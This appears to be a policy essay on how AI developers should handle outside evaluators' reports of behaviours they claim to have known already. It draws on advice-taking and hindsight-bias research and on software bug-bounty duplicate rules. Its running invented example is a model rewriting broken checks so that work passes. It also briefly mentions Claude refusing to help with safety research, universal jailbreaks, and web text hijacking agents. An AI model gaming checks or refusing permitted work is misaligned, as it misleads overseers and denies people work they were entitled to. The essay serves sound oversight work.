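These percentages are not measurements. To measure them, developers would need to know how often their tests detect a real propensity, which they could estimate by deliberately training some models to misbehave and testing them alongside ordinary ones. Even without such figures, the calculation helps readers decide which facts to ask for. For example, whether the evaluator saw the developer's tests can matter more than the report's length.

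### When known findings change decisions

The strength of evidence doesn't by itself determine whether it changes a decision. Suppose that delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit, that releasing a model with the propensity causes a loss of 2, and that a delay would prevent the second loss. The developer should delay if the probability that the model has the propensity is above 50%. At 31%, it would release the model. The independent report changes that decision by raising the probability to 64%, but the half-copied report does not change it.

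Now suppose the harm would be 10 units. The developer should delay if the probability of harm is above 10%, so its own test was already enough to justify a delay. The outside report is equally strong evidence in both cases, but here it changes the decision only if the developer had failed to act on what it knew.

A report can also matter because it shows that a known behaviour is more common than the developer assumed. In the invented case of the rewritten checks, suppose the developer had seen the behaviour and guessed that it occurred in 1 of every 1,000 jobs. At 100,000 jobs a day, that would be about 100 rewritten checks, which a small team could review. At the evaluator's rate of 18 in 200 runs, there would be about 9,000 a day, and the developer's plan for handling them would fail.

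A report on a known behaviour can also show that a fix failed. After a developer retrains its model and gets a negative result on its own retest, the probability that the behaviour remains is about 10%. A positive result on the evaluator's independent retest raises it back to 30%, where it was before anyone checked the fix. The developer may have known about the behaviour for months, but the evidence against the fix is new. It also gives the developer a reason to distrust its own retest, and perhaps other fixes that it checked in the same way.

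Sometimes the developer knew about a risk, accepted it and told nobody. Customers can then learn a great deal from an outside report, even though the developer learns nothing. They may have been using the model for work they would not have given it had they known about the risk. "We already knew" is then a poor defence, since the company could have warned people and did not. The company may have had a good reason for staying silent, such as keeping an attack method secret, but it should be able to give that reason without describing the method.

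### How people use advice

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change an opinion. Psychologists have measured how people actually respond to evidence, mostly by asking for an estimate, showing the person someone else's estimate, and then asking for a final answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used this method in three studies and in a fourth measured how much people would pay for advice. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also formed views of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation was apparently easier to lose than to gain.

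Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, repeated the approach with 30 students, who estimated the dates of 15 historical events. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who first answered 1905 might see that an adviser had answered 1830. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two answers that the student then moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

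A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The advisers were other students, about as accurate as the participants, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible, but the average was 0.27. At that weight, the student would move from 1905 to about 1885. A weight of 0.5 would have given 1867 or 1868, much closer to the true date of 1869.

Students who knew more gave the advice a weight of 0.20, while those who knew less gave it 0.33. In a second study, with 48 participants, the better informed gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer but only 0.17 to advice far from it. If expert staff treat outside reports the same way, they will accept a finding that resembles their own more readily than one that surprises them, although they may learn more from the surprising one.

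Advice helped even when people discounted it, cutting the average error in the first study from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that raising the weight everyone gave the advice to a better level would have brought only a small further gain, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that considering another opinion at all mattered more than weighting it exactly. He also thought that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. An evaluator can reduce this problem by sending transcripts and a full description of the method along with the conclusion.

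*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) later found a higher average weight. It pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants, who moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, though, and think the true figure may be lower. The share was 32% when the adviser was described as low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People's beliefs about the adviser predicted how much weight they gave the advice, but its actual accuracy had no separate effect. A developer could therefore give too much attention to a famous evaluator and too little to an unknown one.

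These averages also combine different responses to advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated people who rejected the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies people rejected advice more often than they compromised, and they seldom adopted it completely. An average of 39% is therefore compatible with many people rejecting the advice entirely.

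The right weight isn't always 50% either. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that it differs between experiments, because people who receive more accurate advice should move more than halfway toward it. A developer with thousands of its own test runs may be right to give a three-day outside test much less than half the weight, but its staff would still need to check that those runs covered the same situations as the outside test.

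### Remembering what one knew

People who learn an outcome may overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It could lead a developer's staff to say, sincerely but wrongly, that they had expected an outside finding.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some were told no outcome, while others were told that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them. All then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description. In one group, students told no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability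 in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also expressed this as a likelihood ratio of about 2, as if the news had roughly doubled the odds that people thought they would have given beforehand.

In a second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than students who had never learned it. In a third, 94 students guessed other people's answers, and those who knew the outcome overestimated by 8.7 points how probable it had seemed to people who didn't.

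Knowing the outcome also changed how the students judged the evidence. One line of the description said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among those who were told no outcome. Similarly, when a developer searches its files after receiving an outside report, a transcript that puzzled someone months earlier may look like a clear early sighting of the behaviour.

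Fischhoff also describes a study that tested people's memory of their own predictions, which is closer to a developer's position. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chance of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

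Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021, in which Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people. They found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same team also tested 608 people on a related experiment about scientific results and found an effect of 0.40.

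*Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but the descriptions are so similar that both may refer to the same study. The bias probably exists, since researchers have found it in many settings, but its size in any particular setting is hard to predict.

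### Why companies may differ

These results come from individuals, mostly answering questions in which they had little at stake. Yaniv's participants worked privately, earned a bonus for accuracy and never had to justify an answer, and he notes that they were largely free of pressure to save face or defend a past decision. A developer writes its reply in public, after spending heavily on a model, and may have staff whose reputations depend on not having missed something. These pressures could make a company discount advice more than an individual would, or claim more foresight than its staff had.

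Companies also have advantages that the participants lacked. A developer can repeat an evaluator's test and search its own messages, whereas a student couldn't look up when the Suez Canal opened. Several people can check a claim before publication. A developer also knows its evaluators and can judge their past work, but participants in 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled received advice through a computer, usually from someone anonymous.

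It is also harder to say what a company knew than what a person knew. One engineer may have seen a behaviour and told nobody, as probably happened with Claude's refusals to help with safety research. A transcript may have gone unread, like the one that recorded Anthropic's fourth incident. A whole team may have been working on a problem that the people deciding on the release had never heard of. In each case somebody could write "we were aware of this internally" without lying, but only in the third had the company investigated the problem, and even then the knowledge had not reached the people who needed it.

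The experiments therefore can't show that any particular developer exaggerated, but they do give a reason to prefer records to memory. According to Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they saw at the time might work.

### A dated record of known issues

A developer could test its own claims that it already knew about a problem by listing known problems before the outside report arrives. The entry for the rewritten checks might read: "10 April: Staff have noticed two cases of the March snapshot rewriting a broken check. The number of runs and the cause are unknown. A decision is due on 1 May." If the evaluator reported 18 cases in 200 runs on 20 April, anyone who read the entry could see that the developer had known of the behaviour but not its rate.

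Scientists use a similar method called preregistration. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes it as writing down and registering research decisions before observing the data, so that others can tell a plan from a later choice. Preregistering may do little to change how expected the results seem to researchers afterward. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* on a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 people who presented posters at conferences. The study found no relationship between preregistering and how expected the presenters later said their results were (a correlation of −0.01). A developer's staff might likewise still feel that they had known all along, but the record would let other people compare that feeling with what the staff had written.

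The developer has to finalize the list early, ideally before testing begins, and separately date anything it adds later. Evaluators often share preliminary results in calls with the developer, so an entry dated the day before the final report might only repeat what the evaluator had said a week earlier.

The developer also has to keep the list from the evaluator, or the two results will no longer be independent. It could instead send the evaluator a cryptographic hash of each entry, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the text. If the developer adds some random characters to each entry before computing the hash, the evaluator cannot work out the entry from the code. The developer can later reveal one entry while keeping the others secret, and the evaluator can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the text. A simpler option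 is to leave the list with a trusted outsider, such as an embedded evaluator who plays no part in the test.

A developer could cheat by writing vague entries in its list of known findings. "The model sometimes deceives people" would seem to cover almost any finding about dishonesty. Requiring each entry to give the snapshot, the conditions and the number of cases would help. A reviewer could also mix the real finding with several invented ones that are plausible but that nobody has observed, then ask someone who doesn't know which one is real to match them against the list. If the list seems to cover most of the invented findings too, a match with the real one is weak evidence that the developer already knew about it.

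A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the developer may not have known about the problem, or someone may have known and not written it down. Developers may also worry that the list could be used against them in a lawsuit, which could discourage staff from recording the most serious problems. A rule that readers give little weight to a developer's claim that it knew about an unrecorded problem would give developers some reason to keep the list complete.

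If the developer's list is good, even findings that were already on it are informative. Suppose the list contains 20 behaviours within the scope of the test, and an evaluator who hasn't seen it finds 10, of which 8 are on the list. The list then probably covers about 80% of what there is to find, which suggests about 25 behaviours in all. The two organisations have found 22 between them, so about 3 remain that neither has seen.

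Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of the next catch already have a mark. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every behaviour is equally easy to find. But both organisations will tend to notice the obvious behaviours, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what remains too low. The estimate is also very uncertain with numbers this small. Still, if only 2 of the evaluator's 10 results were already on the developer's list, the developer would have good reason to keep testing before release.

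## How software security handles flaws that are already known

Software companies often receive reports of flaws they already know about. Many pay outside researchers for reports of new flaws, so they have had to decide when a flaw counts as known and what proof they should give the person who reported it. AI developers apply similar rules to their products, but rarely to outside tests of unreleased models.

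### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher notices that changing one number in a web address brings up another customer's invoices. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and keeps the flaw secret while the company repairs it. The company first acknowledges the report. HackerOne hosts reward programmes for other companies, and its *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* sets a basic target of three business days for a reply from a person, not an automated receipt.

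Staff then try to reproduce the flaw from the researcher's instructions. If they succeed, they rate its severity, often using CVSS, a standard scoring system based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account and what data could leak. For some flaws like the one with the invoices, HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* let a company accept the risk whatever the score. Otherwise the company repairs the flaw, someone checks the repair, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed time, typically 90 days.

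Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives companies 90 days to release a fix. If a company does so, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If it doesn't, the team publishes at 90 days, unless the company commits to a fix within the next 14. Google's researchers had earlier let companies choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws, or about 97%, within the 90 days or the 14-day grace period. There is no matching figure for the earlier period, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the high rate.

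If a company calls a report invalid or refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero's policy is to publish the details, along with its own assessment of the company's response. A company therefore can't keep a report secret by dismissing it.

In July, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero tells the public about each report within about a week of filing it. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) says the notice includes the company, the product, the filing date and the deadline. Attackers learn little from this, but outsiders can later check when the company heard about the flaw. A dated record of known issues would let them check the same for flaws the company discovers itself.

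When a researcher and a company can't agree, or one flaw affects products from dozens of companies, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact everyone affected and help them settle on a publication date. Commercial platforms also do some of this work. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* directs researchers who dispute a decision to HackerOne's mediation service. HackerOne is less neutral than a coordinator that neither side pays, because its customers are the companies.

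### When a report is a duplicate

Bug bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This gives a company a financial reason to call later reports duplicates.

A report usually counts as a duplicate if the fix for an earlier report would also have fixed it. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* explains this test for the platform Intigriti, and *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, from the platform Bugcrowd, shortens it to "touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug". Ten similar flaws in different parts of a website probably need ten repairs, so they earn ten rewards. If 50 pages lack the same protection and one change would add it to all of them, only the first report earns a reward.

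Even for code, the platforms differ in how they treat related flaws. The number of root causes depends on how far back someone traces the flaws. HackerOne recommends full payment for the first three reports of a systemic flaw, while Bugcrowd recommends it for only one. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* treats flaws at two addresses on the same site as separate, even if both come from poor checking of users' input.

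When two researchers report the same flaw, a company can let the second researcher read the first one's report, according to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*. When the company says its own staff had already found the flaw, the HackerOne framework says it should call the report an internal duplicate only if it can show that it knew about the flaw before the researcher reported it. The evidence can be a redacted screenshot or a written statement that cites an internal ticket, but it should include a clear date and refer to the same root cause. Better programmes also explain why one fix resolves both findings and acknowledge that the researcher found the flaw independently.

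HackerOne doesn't enforce this, and the company prepares the evidence itself. But an employee who might otherwise write "we were aware of this" without checking would have to look up the ticket to give its number and date.

Cantina, a competing platform, requires researchers who dispute a duplicate ruling to provide new proof, such as a different root cause, and doesn't show them the original finding (Rao, *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*). Withholding the original may protect the first researcher's work, but it makes it hard for the second to prove that their report is different.

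A duplicate report can still earn a reward if it shows that a flaw is more serious than the first report did. For example, the first report might show only that a flaw can open a harmless pop-up, while the second uses the same flaw to take over accounts. HackerOne suggests a bonus for the second report. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the company pays the difference between the bounties for the two severity levels. A company may also treat another report as new if it has left the flaw unrepaired for too long. The framework suggests limits of 90 days for critical flaws, 180 days for serious ones and a year for any flaw.

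HackerOne's standards treat a way to bypass a completed fix as a new finding. In one example, a company blocks the reported attack with a filter instead of fixing the underlying code, and later has to pay again for a variant that gets past the filter. Bugcrowd calls such a filter a half-measure.

AI has made duplicate reports more common. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the period of secrecy before publication. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that HackerOne now uses AI agents to close obvious duplicates. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that private reports have lost much of their value because maintainers and attackers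 can run the same AI models as the researchers. The hard part is now working out which reports are real.

If he is right, a duplicate report means attackers can probably find the flaw too, so the company should repair it sooner even if it owes the second researcher nothing. This applies less to an unreleased model, since most attackers can't use it yet.

### AI developers' own programmes

Anthropic runs a security bounty through HackerOne. Under its May 2026 rules, it rewards only the first report that it can fully reproduce, and pays once for each underlying issue. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but does not promise to show evidence when it says it already knew about a flaw.

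Anthropic also gave unusual advance notice in the rules that it was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, and would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would resolve them. Researchers at least knew this before they spent time on the problem. But only Anthropic can judge what the unfinished fix would have covered, so the notice could excuse it from paying for a flaw its engineers had never considered.

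This bounty excludes model behaviour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers one part of it, paying up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model to give harmful answers to many different questions. The company doesn't define "novel". Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier round, which tested safeguards that the company had not yet deployed. Reward programmes can therefore work before release, at least for safeguards.

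Google had a public dispute over known flaws in Antigravity, its AI programming tool. Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described five weaknesses in the tool the week after its release. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported some of the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. Google began listing known issues publicly only after researchers had started to report them. The list included attacks that could steal data or run an attacker's code. Google (2023) does not reward reports of AI issues it already knows about, so reports of these attacks were ineligible, as Willison pointed out.

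Google may well have had internal tickets from before the release, but a public list that appeared after the reports can't show this. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard. A dated ticket for each flaw, as HackerOne recommends, would have shown who knew first. If the tickets predated the release, they would also have shown that Google released the tool with flaws it knew about, which is worse for users than an honest oversight.

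### The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a reporting system for AI based partly on software practice. The problem, as *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) summarizes it, is that researchers who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know what to report or to whom. Many report nothing, and others tell only one developer even when the flaw also affects other developers' systems.

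A proposed standard form for AI flaw reports identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds tags to help developers set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, the proposal also recommends statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Ordinary software reports don't need these statistics, but a finding that a model rewrote checks means little without a rate, such as 18 in 200 runs.

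They also want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Terms of service often prohibited safety research, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. Under the proposal, a developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules. External evaluators with a contract need this promise less because the developer has already authorized their tests.

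A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that affect several developers. It would send each report to the companies that build, host or use the affected models, to government agencies and, after a delay, to the public. It would also set the length of the delay for sensitive flaws. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A centre that told 20 companies about an unfixed jailbreak would run the same risks, but without the centre some of those companies might learn of the jailbreak only from an attack.

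Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. The programme, which runs on Bugcrowd according to SecurityWeek, is narrower than the proposal. A hijack must work at least half the time, and flaws outside the listed categories need "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that OpenAI excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

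OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks separately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five of the programme's biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

Legal protection and coordination have advanced less evenly. In its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers it decides have acted in good faith, and never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the non-disclosure agreement in its model safety programme restricts the disclosure of jailbreaks, which may well work on several companies' models. The security rules give an email address for reporting model safety problems in general, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate. The programmes' published rules mention neither a form shared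 between developers nor a common centre.

### Which rules suit unreleased models

The requirement to reproduce a finding also applies to AI models, but the evaluator and developer have to agree on the number of runs. Many software flaws can be reproduced every time, so a company can reasonably close a report if careful attempts fail. A model that rewrites broken checks in 9% of runs would not do so in any of 10 runs about 39% of the time. The developer would need 32 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI's threshold of 50% would exclude this finding. Such a threshold helps a public programme handle reports from thousands of strangers, but it makes little sense for a few evaluators whom the developer has chosen.

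Paying only the first finder would also be a mistake for AI developers. Once a company has reproduced a software flaw, a second report adds little evidence that the flaw exists, but a second measurement of how often a model misbehaves is much more useful, especially when the developer's staff have seen only a few cases. Developers often hire evaluators to confirm results, so the fee shouldn't depend on whether a finding is new.

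Asking whether one fix would solve both problems is a poor way to tell whether two findings about a model's behaviour are duplicates. A code repair usually changes one part of a program, but retraining can change many behaviours at once, so two unrelated findings could look like duplicates because the same retraining removed both. The causes of a behaviour are also often uncertain, as they were with the early Claude Opus 4. Comparing the behaviour, the conditions in which it occurs and how often it occurs would be more practical.

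Bugcrowd's slogan is easier to apply. If an outside report leads the developer to retrain the model, add a monitor or warn customers, the report contributed something, even if staff had seen the behaviour before. The developer could claim that it had already planned the change, but this could be checked by looking for a ticket from before the report.

HackerOne's standard of proof for internal duplicates could apply to AI developers almost unchanged. Besides the ticket's date, a developer would only have to give the snapshot and the number of cases. Anderson recommends that companies give Intigriti's staff a list of known flaws in advance, so the practice of leaving such a list with an outsider already exists. Expiry would have to depend on the model version as well as the date, since a ticket about an early snapshot doesn't cover the released model.

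The same goes for partial fixes. If the released model still rewrites checks in 11 of 200 runs, the evaluator's result should get a new entry and a new reply, just as a bypass of a software patch should. Bugcrowd's objection to filters is too strict here, because developers can't always train a behaviour away and may have to rely on monitoring. They should still disclose whether they trained the behaviour away or are monitoring for it, because a monitor may not cover every customer.

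A 90-day deadline doesn't suit a snapshot, which the public may never use. If an evaluator reported the rewritten checks on 20 April and the developer released the model in mid-May, the deadline would fall on 19 July, after customers had used the model for two months. A better rule would require the developer to reply before release and let the evaluator publish on release day or soon afterwards.

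Some findings would need a longer delay. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because turning it into an attack usually takes much more work. A universal jailbreak may need no further work. The rewritten checks are of little use to an attacker, so they wouldn't need a longer delay for this reason.

Project Zero's rule on refusals would make the biggest difference. A developer that said it already knew about a behaviour and had decided to accept it would have to let the evaluator publish the finding with its own assessment. Many software researchers don't have this right either. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report can stay confidential because the company rejected a request to publish it or never answered. This is similar to the publication approval in OpenAI's contracts. Project Zero can insist on its terms because it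 mostly studies products that anyone can obtain. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, so it would have to get the same right from a contract or a law.
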